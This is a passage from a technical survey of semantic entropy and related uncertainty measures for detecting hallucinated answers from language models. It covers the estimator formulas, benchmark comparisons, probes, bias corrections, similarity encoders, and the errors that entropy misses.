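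The main estimator of Farquhar and colleagues also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. It adds up the probabilities $\tilde p(s)$ of the answers in each cluster, divides by the total over all clusters, and takes the entropy:

$$P(C_i)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}\tilde p(s)}{\sum_j\sum_{s\in C_j}\tilde p(s)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

Length normalisation makes the division necessary. Each $\tilde p(s)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is usually much larger than the probability of the whole answer, so the sums can exceed 1. Suppose the seven Canberra answers have a $\tilde p$ of 0.8 each, the two Sydney answers 0.6 each and the Melbourne answer 0.5. The cluster totals are 5.6, 1.2 and 0.5. Putting these directly into the entropy formula gives −9.5 nats, but entropy cannot be negative. Dividing them by their total of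 7.3 gives 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07, and a semantic entropy of 0.68 nats.

The 2023 estimator was different. As printed in *Semantic Uncertainty*, it averages the surprisals of the clusters, giving each cluster equal weight:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{2023}=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\ln p(C_i\mid x)$$

*Semantic Uncertainty* calls its estimator of semantic entropy unbiased, but it is unbiased only if each cluster counts once for every answer sampled from it. The printed formula counts each cluster just once, so for three clusters with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it gives 1.42 nats, above the 1.10-nat maximum for three meanings. Farquhar and colleagues report that the later version, which weights clusters by probability, gave much better results.

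Weighting by probability can also distort the entropy estimate when the same answer is sampled more than once. Likely answers already appear more often in the sample, so adding their probabilities for every copy counts their likelihood twice. For example, a model might give only one-word answers, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its ten samples might split 7, 2 and 1. Adding the probabilities over all ten copies gives totals of 4.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.35 nats. The discrete estimator gives the correct value of 0.80 nats.

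The discrete version also works when a model's provider does not reveal probabilities, as with GPT-4 at the time, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted one. They estimated that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. Researchers have since looked for estimators that need less computation and for better ways to cluster answers.

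### How well it flagged wrong answers in 2024

*Semantic Uncertainty* first tested the method on OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. On the largest model tested, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on questions about a passage. Ten answers to a trivia question contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia but only 0.66 on the passage questions. The paper used word overlap to decide which answers were right, a method that can distort comparisons between detectors.

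Farquhar and colleagues replaced word overlap with GPT-4 as the judge and ran a larger study, which *Nature* published in June 2024. It covered five datasets:

- TriviaQA, on trivia
- SQuAD, on general knowledge
- BioASQ, on the life sciences
- NQ-Open, on real Google searches
- SVAMP, on school arithmetic

They took 400 test questions from each dataset and removed any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The six models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

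The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 30 combinations of dataset and model.

| Detector | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over clusters of meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over the sampled wordings, normalised for length | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

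Unlike P(True) and embedding regression, semantic entropy needs no labelled answers. In P(True), the model is given its ten sampled answers and its best answer, and is prompted to judge whether the best answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence. The prompt also contains up to 20 solved examples, so P(True) uses some labelled data. Embedding regression uses more, because it trains a logistic regression to predict whether the answer will be right from the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. It did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

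Semantic entropy had a steady advantage, with an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested it might become more competitive on very capable models.

They infer from these results that confabulations make up a large part of the models' errors. A trained classifier can in principle learn to spot any kind of error, including consistent ones, whereas semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between samples, yet semantic entropy still performed better. The inference depends on how good the classifier was, and this one was a simple regression trained on 400 questions per dataset. A better classifier might have found many consistent errors that this one missed.

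The study did not compare semantic entropy with the perplexity of the single best answer, which needs no extra samples, so it cannot show that semantic entropy beats the alternative that takes the least compute. The study also asked the models for complete sentences, which gave them more ways to word each answer. This extra variation adds noise to naive entropy and gives clustering more to correct.

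### Biographies and other long text

Comparing whole paragraphs reveals little about any one claim, because two versions of a paragraph may agree on some claims and differ on others. Regenerating each sentence does not solve this, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. The model would then look uncertain about the facts when it was only uncertain about which fact to mention next.

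Farquhar and colleagues get around this by turning each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. The algorithm computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
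5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

If a biography states that a chemist studied in Leeds, one of the questions might be "Where did she study?" The score would be high if the new answers were Leeds, York and Durham, and zero if all three were Leeds.

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them wrong. GPT-4 often declined to answer the follow-up questions, so the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

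Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two baselines. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other was a version of P(True) that used the share of "yes" replies among ten. When the detectors were used to discard doubtful claims, P(True) did slightly better once the most doubtful 20% were removed. The test had only 45 wrong claims about 21 people, so small differences like this are uncertain. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a typical biography had about seven claims and needed nearly 130 extra answers. According to Farquhar and colleagues, most of its mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

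For this test they also loosened the clustering rule, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", fixing the failure in the BSkyB example. But if "1998" is the first member of a cluster, "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998" can both join it, although they contradict each other.

### How it ranks on newer models

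Newer models have replaced all of those in the *Nature* study, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged when it came out that this had already begun. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 600 responses. Semantic entropy, calculated with the discrete estimator from five samples per question, came fourth with an AUROC of 0.527. Asking the model to rate its own confidence came first with 0.688, followed by agreement among samples with 0.638.

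Semantic entropy ranked fourth of the six detectors only after Cherif reversed its score, which had been slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Cherif also reversed the scores of two other detectors. Without these reversals, semantic entropy would have had the lowest AUROC of the six, at 0.473.

Cherif's explanation is that small models repeat the same common misconception when they are wrong but phrase right answers in varied ways. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) likewise notes that methods based on meaning may provide little evidence when a model repeats the same wrong meaning. But the results for individual datasets do not fit this explanation well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit misconceptions, the flipped score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original score did slightly better than chance. The flip helped most on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice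 science questions, where it raised the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70. Only five of the 200 ARC-Challenge answers were wrong, and all five came from one model. HalluScan is therefore weak evidence that semantic entropy tends to be higher for small models' right answers than for their wrong ones, though it shows that the method did little better than chance in that setting.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also found low scores for semantic entropy in a larger comparison of 16 detectors. The 17 datasets covered tasks including question answering, mathematics, programming and summarisation. On all four main models, semantic entropy had the lowest average AUROC of the five detectors based on output probabilities. The table compares it with perplexity, both on average and on TriviaQA, the dataset closest to the questions semantic entropy was designed for.

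| Model | Semantic entropy, all datasets | Perplexity, all datasets | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Perplexity, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On trivia, semantic entropy still separates right from wrong answers reasonably well, but perplexity does better without any extra samples. Asking the model whether its own answer is correct also beat semantic entropy on average, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.72, which fits the earlier suggestion that such methods would become more competitive. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, reached 0.73 to 0.78. It had labelled examples from each dataset, but its success weakens the argument, based on the *Nature* results, that most errors are confabulations.

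Some of the shortfall may come from how Li and colleagues implemented the method. They used five samples instead of ten and a different entailment model, and the procedure they describe weights each sample by its sequence probability without normalising for length. With long answers, a single sample can then dominate. If two solutions to a mathematics problem have surprisals of 10 and 20 nats, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the semantic entropy is close to zero even if they reach different answers. This may help explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two long solutions can also fail to entail each other even when they agree on the final number.

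Changes in the models are another possible cause. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that instruction-tuned models may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, so semantic entropy has little variation to measure. However, the *Nature* study also used instruction-tuned models, so tuning alone cannot explain the difference. Aichberger and colleagues and Villani and colleagues also found that scores from a single response matched or beat semantic entropy on short questions, so the low ranking is not limited to one implementation.

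## How can semantic entropy be estimated cheaply and accurately?

Estimating semantic entropy usually requires sampling about ten extra answers per question. The estimate still tends to be too low, because ten answers can miss some of the model's possible meanings. It also depends on the accuracy of a classifier that groups answers by meaning. Researchers have made progress on all three problems, but so far improving the classifier has helped error detection much more than correcting for missed meanings has.

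### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

Semantic entropy probes avoid the extra answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained theirs in four steps:

1. Save the hidden state at one token while the model answers a question.
2. Sample ten more answers and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
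3. Find the threshold that best divides the entropies of all the training questions into a low group and a high group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state.

Training requires no reference answers. Afterwards, the probe needs only the answer that the model was going to write anyway.

On short answers from four models, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They were only slightly less accurate when applied to the last token of the question, so a system could decline a question without generating an answer. Some of the highest scores may simply reflect probes detecting yes-no questions, which are common in one dataset and allow few meanings. A second test gives more convincing evidence. Adding a passage that contained the answer cut Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy on trivia questions from 1.84 to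 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with probes trained directly to predict whether answers were correct. Both kinds detected errors about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes had AUROCs 0.02 to 0.11 higher, perhaps because a model's uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Semantic entropy estimated from ten sampled answers still detected errors better than either kind of probe.

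### Getting more from each answer

With two sampled answers, discrete semantic entropy has only two possible values: zero if the answers agree and 0.69 nats if they do not. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, get a finer estimate by treating the probabilities of the meanings as unknown and averaging the entropy over all the values they might have. They start from a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and update it with the number of answers $c_j$ for each meaning. For $N$ answers, $K$ possible meanings and a prior weight of $\alpha$ per meaning, the expected entropy is

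$$\mathbb{E}[H]=\psi(N+K\alpha+1)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{c_j+\alpha}{N+K\alpha}\,\psi(c_j+\alpha+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With three possible meanings and $\alpha=1$, two answers that agree give 0.78 nats instead of zero, because two answers are weak evidence that the model is certain.

The method then uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. The probability of a meaning must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct wordings in the sample. For example, if a model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and there are three possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.39 nats. This constraint makes the estimate useful even with a single answer. Since the number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, Ciosek and colleagues average over a range of values, weighting each by how often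 it occurred in 200 training prompts.

Averaged over three models and four datasets, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.75 with two answers per question, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five answers, the scores were 0.78 and 0.76. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, so it can stop early on easy questions and sample more on hard ones. Used this way, it needed 41% fewer answers on average to match the original method's error detection.

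The log-probability of a single answer scored only 0.64 on average in these tests, but perplexity beat semantic entropy in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues. Which approach does better evidently depends on the models, the datasets and how researchers judge the answers.

### Correcting for meanings the sample missed

Discrete semantic entropy is a plug-in estimate, because it puts the observed share of each meaning into the entropy formula. In the Australian example, where Melbourne has a probability of 0.1, a sample of ten answers misses it 35% of the time, and the plug-in estimate averages 0.69 nats instead of the true 0.80. The shortfall grows with the number of meanings. For ten equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 2.30 nats, but the estimate from ten answers averages 1.77. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues,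 2025) confirmed that discrete semantic entropy underestimates the true value for language models.

The total probability of the meanings that a sample misses is its missing mass. The classic Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of meanings that appear exactly once, divided by the number of answers. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the estimate is 0.1. The Chao–Shen estimator, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, shrinks the observed shares to make room for this missing mass $m$. It then divides each meaning's contribution by the chance that $n$ answers would include that meaning at all:

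$$\hat H=-\sum_i\frac{\tilde p_i\ln\tilde p_i}{1-(1-\tilde p_i)^n},\qquad \tilde p_i=(1-m)\frac{n_i}{n}$$

The correction gives 1.00 nats for the 7, 2, 1 split, so it can overshoot even though it helps on average. It fails if all ten answers differ, because the estimated missing mass is then 1 and every share is scaled to zero.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, keep this formula but estimate the missing mass differently. Before sampling, a meaning with probability $p$ is expected to add $p(1-p)^n$ to the missing mass, which is its probability times the chance that all $n$ answers miss it. SENECA tries a value of $m$, shrinks the observed shares $\hat p_i$ by $1-m$, and spreads $m$ evenly over an estimated number $\nu$ of unseen meanings. It then computes the missing mass that these probabilities imply and adjusts $m$ until the two values match:

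$$m=(1-m)\sum_i\hat p_i\bigl(1-(1-m)\hat p_i\bigr)^n+m\left(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\right)^n$$

If ten answers all differ and $\nu$ is 10, the solution is 0.59, which the entropy formula can use.

In simulations with ten samples, SENECA was much more accurate than the plug-in estimate when meanings outnumbered samples. For equally likely meanings, it reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.39 to 0.49 nats. The benefit for detecting wrong answers was far smaller. Across five language models and six datasets, SENECA and four other corrected estimators all scored above standard semantic entropy, but the combined AUROCs of the five were within 0.0006 of one another.

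A correction that raises most estimates by similar amounts barely changes their ranking, and AUROC depends on that ranking. SENECA and the plug-in estimate both give zero when all the answers share a meaning. The best detector in the comparison, $U_{\mathrm{EigV}}$, estimates the number of meanings rather than entropy. McCabe and colleagues had also found that the estimated number of meanings flags wrong answers at least as well as many scores that are more elaborate.

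### Using degrees of similarity

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi) divides every method of this kind into an operator and an aggregator. The operator compares each pair of answers to fill a table of similarities, and the aggregator turns that table into one uncertainty score. In semantic entropy, the operator is the entailment classifier, and the aggregator clusters the answers and computes the entropy over the clusters.

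Kernel language entropy is a different aggregator, which keeps degrees of similarity instead of forcing each pair to be the same or different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) defines it as the von Neumann entropy of a similarity matrix whose diagonal adds up to 1. This equals the Shannon entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{KLE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with 7, 2 and 1 answers in each, and similarity is 1 within a meaning and 0 between meanings. Dividing the similarity matrix by ten gives eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the rest zero. Their entropy is 0.80 nats, the same as the discrete semantic entropy.

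The two measures differ when answers partly match. For the three BSkyB answers, whose semantic entropy was 0.64 nats, the eigenvalue formula gives 0.30 nats if the year and the full date have a similarity of 0.8. In practice, the method first treats the similarities as links in a graph and spreads them along it with a matrix such as $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the graph Laplacian. The Laplacian has each answer's total similarity on the diagonal and the negated pairwise similarities elsewhere.

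### Deciding whether two answers agree

Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have focused mostly on aggregators, but that most of the errors come from the operators, which were borrowed from other tasks. They tested three common operators on pairs of answers that either clearly agreed or clearly disagreed, and compared them with an encoder of their own.

| Operator | Pairs of answers | Ideal score | Operator's score | New encoder's score |
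|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| The model's own hidden states | A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | Low | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment classifier | The shortest and longest right answers to a question | High | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Entailment classifier | A right sentence and the bare name | High | 0.27 | 0.57 |

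The sentence encoder gives a high score to "written by Charles Darwin" and "written by Alfred Wallace" because the two sentences are otherwise almost identical. The entailment classifier has the opposite fault. As in the BSkyB example, it separates "Charles Darwin" from a longer answer that adds the year of publication. Different operators use different scales, and a high score for contradictory answers is harmless if answers that agree score even higher. Their effect on error detection is therefore a better way to compare them than their raw scores.

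The new encoder reads the question together with one answer and outputs a list of numbers, and the similarity of two answers is the inner product of their lists. To train it, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions and had another language model mark them right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example has two right answers, $a$ and $b$, and a wrong answer $w$ to the same question, with the loss

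$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,w)-s(a,b)+0.2\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when the similarity between the right answers exceeds the similarity between $a$ and $w$ by at least 0.2. Because all three answers are about the same topic, the encoder has to learn which words express the fact. Using wrong answers to the same question gave a final AUROC of 0.759 with the spectral aggregator, compared with 0.705 for answers to other questions. This aggregator applies the eigenvalue formula directly to the encoder's similarities.

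The encoder learns whether two statements agree, not whether they are true. It gave a similarity of 0.98 to two statements that France's capital is Madrid, so a model that repeats the same mistake still has low semantic entropy.

Hoche and colleagues then put the encoder into existing methods without changing the aggregators. They tested six other models on three text datasets and three sets of questions about images, with 20 sampled answers per question. The table gives mean AUROCs over the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

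| Aggregator | Original operator | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, best version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Spectral entropy of similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and the encoder improved 120 of 126 individual comparisons. It also cut the time for comparing answers from more than a second per question to about 0.03 seconds, because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair. The 0.03 seconds does not include sampling the 20 answers.

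With the new encoder, the choice of aggregator seems to matter less. The semantic entropy results use a similarity threshold of 0.5 for putting two answers in the same cluster. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved the score of discrete semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, close to the best result in the table.

These results also suggest one reason why semantic entropy ranked low in other recent comparisons. The prompts set no limit on answer length, and the entailment classifier fails on long answers. On one set of web questions, semantic entropy with the original operator had a mean AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, and the new encoder raised it to 0.72. But the original operator, a version of DeBERTa, was a relatively weak baseline, and a large language model such as the GPT-3.5 that Farquhar and colleagues used might have closed part of the gap. The encoder also had the advantage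 of learning from answers marked right or wrong, although none came from the models or datasets in the test.

The encoder can also improve scores computed from a single answer. The size of its internal numbers at each token indicates how much that token affects the comparison, so it can be used to weight the tokens. In 232 correct responses to trivia questions, the token with the most weight was part of the answer itself 72% of the time, compared with 4% for a random token. Weighting token entropy by this size raised its mean AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678, although it made the results worse on one of the six datasets.

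### How many answers a noisy judge requires

Any operator will still make some mistakes. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) shows how much these mistakes limit even the best possible estimator. In its model, a judge calls two answers equivalent with probability $q+\Delta$ if they share a meaning and $q$ if they do not. A perfect judge has $q=0$ and $\Delta=1$, while a judge with $\Delta=0$ provides no information.

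If $\Delta$ is very small, no method can reliably sort the answers by meaning, but an estimator can still recover the entropy given enough answers. It averages the judge's judgments over many small sets of answers to estimate how often two, three or more random answers share a meaning. For example, if three meanings have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two random answers share a meaning 54% of the time and three do so 35% of the time. Those two rates determine the three probabilities, and therefore the entropy.

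For $n$ answers and at most $K$ meanings, the accuracy with a weak judge depends on

$$N=n^K\Delta^{2K-2}$$

With three meanings, halving $\Delta$ divides $N$ by 16, so keeping the same accuracy takes about 2.5 times as many answers. The worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ if all three meanings are common, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ if two of them may be rare.

Estimation is harder still when the judge recognises some meanings more easily than others, perhaps because the answers expressing them are shorter. Yu and Liu (2026) prove this in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, even when the judge's error rates are known exactly. With three meanings, offsetting a halved $\Delta$ then takes about three times as many answers. According to *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026),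 the difficulty generally falls between these two cases if the judge's false matches also depend on which two meanings it compares.

The formulas describe how the error changes as the number of answers grows very large, so they don't show whether ten answers are enough. They also assume that the judge's mistakes on different pairs are independent. A real classifier that misjudges a short answer paired with a long one will probably misjudge similar pairs too, and sampling more answers with the same wording would not average out that mistake.

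## Which errors does entropy miss?

Entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that almost always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has the same low entropy as one that almost always names Canberra. Entropy also raises false alarms on questions with several good answers. Researchers have tried scoring logits instead of probabilities, comparing several models, and fine-tuning models to give more varied answers. These methods catch some consistent errors, but they can still miss a misconception that a model has learned well or that several models share.

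### Why consistent errors have low entropy

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia. The first gives Canberra a probability of 0.98 and Sydney 0.02, and the second gives Canberra 0.02 and Sydney 0.98. Both have an entropy of 0.10 nats, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which city is the capital. Perplexity and semantic entropy have the same limitation. Sampling more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the same low value. Farquhar and colleagues excluded errors like the second model's when they limited their method to confabulations.

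How many errors entropy misses depends on how often models repeat a wrong answer. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Llama 3 8B answered each SQuAD question ten times, and for about 12% of its errors all ten answers were identical. Semantic entropy is zero for at least that share of errors, because differently worded answers can also have the same meaning. One question was what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The model answered "Orange", the team's usual colour, in all nine samples shown, but the uniforms were white.

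In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions where a model's sampled answers all had the same meaning. Qwen3-8B's answers to these questions were wrong 44% of the time on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 25% of the time on TriviaQA.

Programs show the same pattern. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B each write six programs for every easy problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Among the problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, at least five programs behaved in the same wrong way in 49% of problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B.

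### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a hard test for entropy because its 817 questions target misconceptions that people often repeat. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B. Across four models, two of them versions of the much older GPT-2, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and from 0.51 to 0.52 for token entropy. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the values within each group varied by more than the gap between the groups.

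Asking the model whether its answer was correct did not solve the problem. For Qwen2-7B, this method had an AUROC of only 0.64 in one TruthfulQA test and 0.48 in another, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets. Classifiers that used the hidden states of the same four models reached 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA, which suggests that a model's hidden states can contain information about correctness that its output probabilities do not show.

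However, the classifiers had an advantage in this comparison. They were trained on labelled answers, and they classified right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark instead of answers the model had written. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they transferred poorly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the average for Qwen2-7B from 0.66 to 0.91.

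### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A model can also become consistent partway through a response. Once it has written a false date, it may continue confidently with further claims that fit that date. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this by comparing each model with a stronger one, which he calls the oracle. For a candidate token $x$, the disagreement between the model $M$ and the oracle $O$ is

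$$\delta(x)=\ln p_M(x)-\ln p_O(x)$$

Averaging over tokens drawn from the model, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

The bias is the average disagreement, and the risk measures how much the disagreement varies across candidate tokens. Token entropy appears only in the bias, which equals the oracle's average surprisal on the model's tokens minus the model's token entropy.

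In the Australian example, the model's probabilities are 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. If the oracle's probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, then $\delta$ is −0.33 for Canberra and 2.30 for each of the other two cities. The squared bias is 0.21 and the risk is 1.45. If the oracle's probabilities instead equal the model's, the squared bias and the risk are both zero. The model's token entropy is 0.80 nats in both cases, so it does not determine the risk.

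This is true by definition, since no score computed from one model's probabilities can fully determine its disagreement with another model. Entropy could still rise and fall with risk in practice. To test this, Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual answers, and used Qwen3-14B as the oracle. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, searched the web to check each claim. The table shows how each quantity changed around the first unsupported claim in the 8-billion-parameter model's responses. The half-life is the time the spike took to lose half its height, and the last column gives the level at which each quantity settled.

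| Quantity (nats) | Before | At the error | Half-life (tokens) | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Bias | 0.29 | 1.19 | 2.8 | 0.38 |
| Risk (standard deviation of δ) | 0.75 | 1.51 | 4.4 | 0.82 |

Across the four model sizes, entropy had a half-life of 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, and risk had a half-life of 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a fluent continuation soon becomes easy to predict, even though the false statement stays in the text and affects everything after it.

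There is a difference in timing, but it is short. Once the spikes had faded, entropy settled 11% to 45% above its earlier level, depending on the model, while the standard deviation of $\delta$ settled at most 9% above its earlier level, so these figures do not show that risk stays high for the rest of a response while entropy returns to normal. When the oracle was DeepSeek-V3, a model from another family, the half-life of risk was also shorter, at 0.9 to 2.2 tokens.

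Errors tended to follow one another. In responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%.

Chakrabarti then measured semantic entropy on the first unsupported claim in a run and on the unsupported claims directly after it. For each claim, a classifier judged whether each of 25 sampled responses entailed it, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy over these three labels. Average scores were 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many later claims (10,900) as first claims (2,858).

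This result is weaker evidence of confident errors than it looks. The 25 responses each started from the prompt, so the scores do not measure how certain the model was after making the first error. A low score can also mean that the other responses never mentioned the subject. If one response entails a claim and the other 24 neither entail nor contradict it, the score is 0.17 nats, about the average for the later claims. The comparison also leaves out supported claims. If their scores fall by a similar amount later in a response, semantic entropy could separate right from wrong claims as well there as it does earlier.

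An intervention gives more direct evidence that risk contributes to later errors. When the model gave unusually little probability to the oracle's preferred token, Chakrabarti briefly replaced the model's distribution with one in which $\delta$ had the same average but varied less. With the best settings, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 35% to 13% in a test of only 23 responses. The method needs the oracle at every step, and Chakrabarti chose the best settings after seeing the results, so he treats the reduction as an upper limit.

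The oracle is also an imperfect proxy for the truth. If it makes the same error as the model, both bias and risk can be close to zero even though the answer is wrong. The largest oracle from the Qwen3 family had 32 billion parameters, and all the models ran with reasoning mode off, so the results may not hold for much larger models or long chains of reasoning.

### Questions with several good answers

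Entropy can also be high when a model's answer is correct. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* gives an example from NQ-Open, where Llama 3 8B was asked where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body. Its low-temperature answer, the body's cells, counted as correct. The varied samples named neutrophils, phagocytes and enzymes, among other things. Neutrophils are a type of phagocyte and use enzymes to make hydrogen peroxide, so these answers are compatible, but a test for mutual entailment puts them in separate clusters. The high entropy was partly justified, because another sample named catalase, an enzyme that breaks hydrogen peroxide down.

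A question that asks for one cause of a war can have several correct answers with different meanings, so a better entailment classifier would not remove this problem. Wei and colleagues avoid it by considering only programming tasks with a single correct behaviour. For open-ended questions, lowering the threshold for flagging an answer catches more errors but also flags more good answers.

### Scoring logits instead of probabilities

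Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit in the Australian example leaves the probabilities at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the entropy at 0.80 nats. Ma and colleagues argue that this discarded level carries information, because logits tend to be higher on inputs that resemble a model's training data. Their score, Semantic Energy, groups $n$ sampled answers by meaning and gives each cluster $C$ the uncertainty

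$$U(C)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in C}\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the token written at position $t$ and $T_y$ is the length of answer $y$. Higher logits give a lower score. If all the answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero for every such question, but Semantic Energy can still differ from one question to the next.

The table gives AUROCs for all questions and for those where every sampled answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy scores exactly 0.5 on the second group.

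| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

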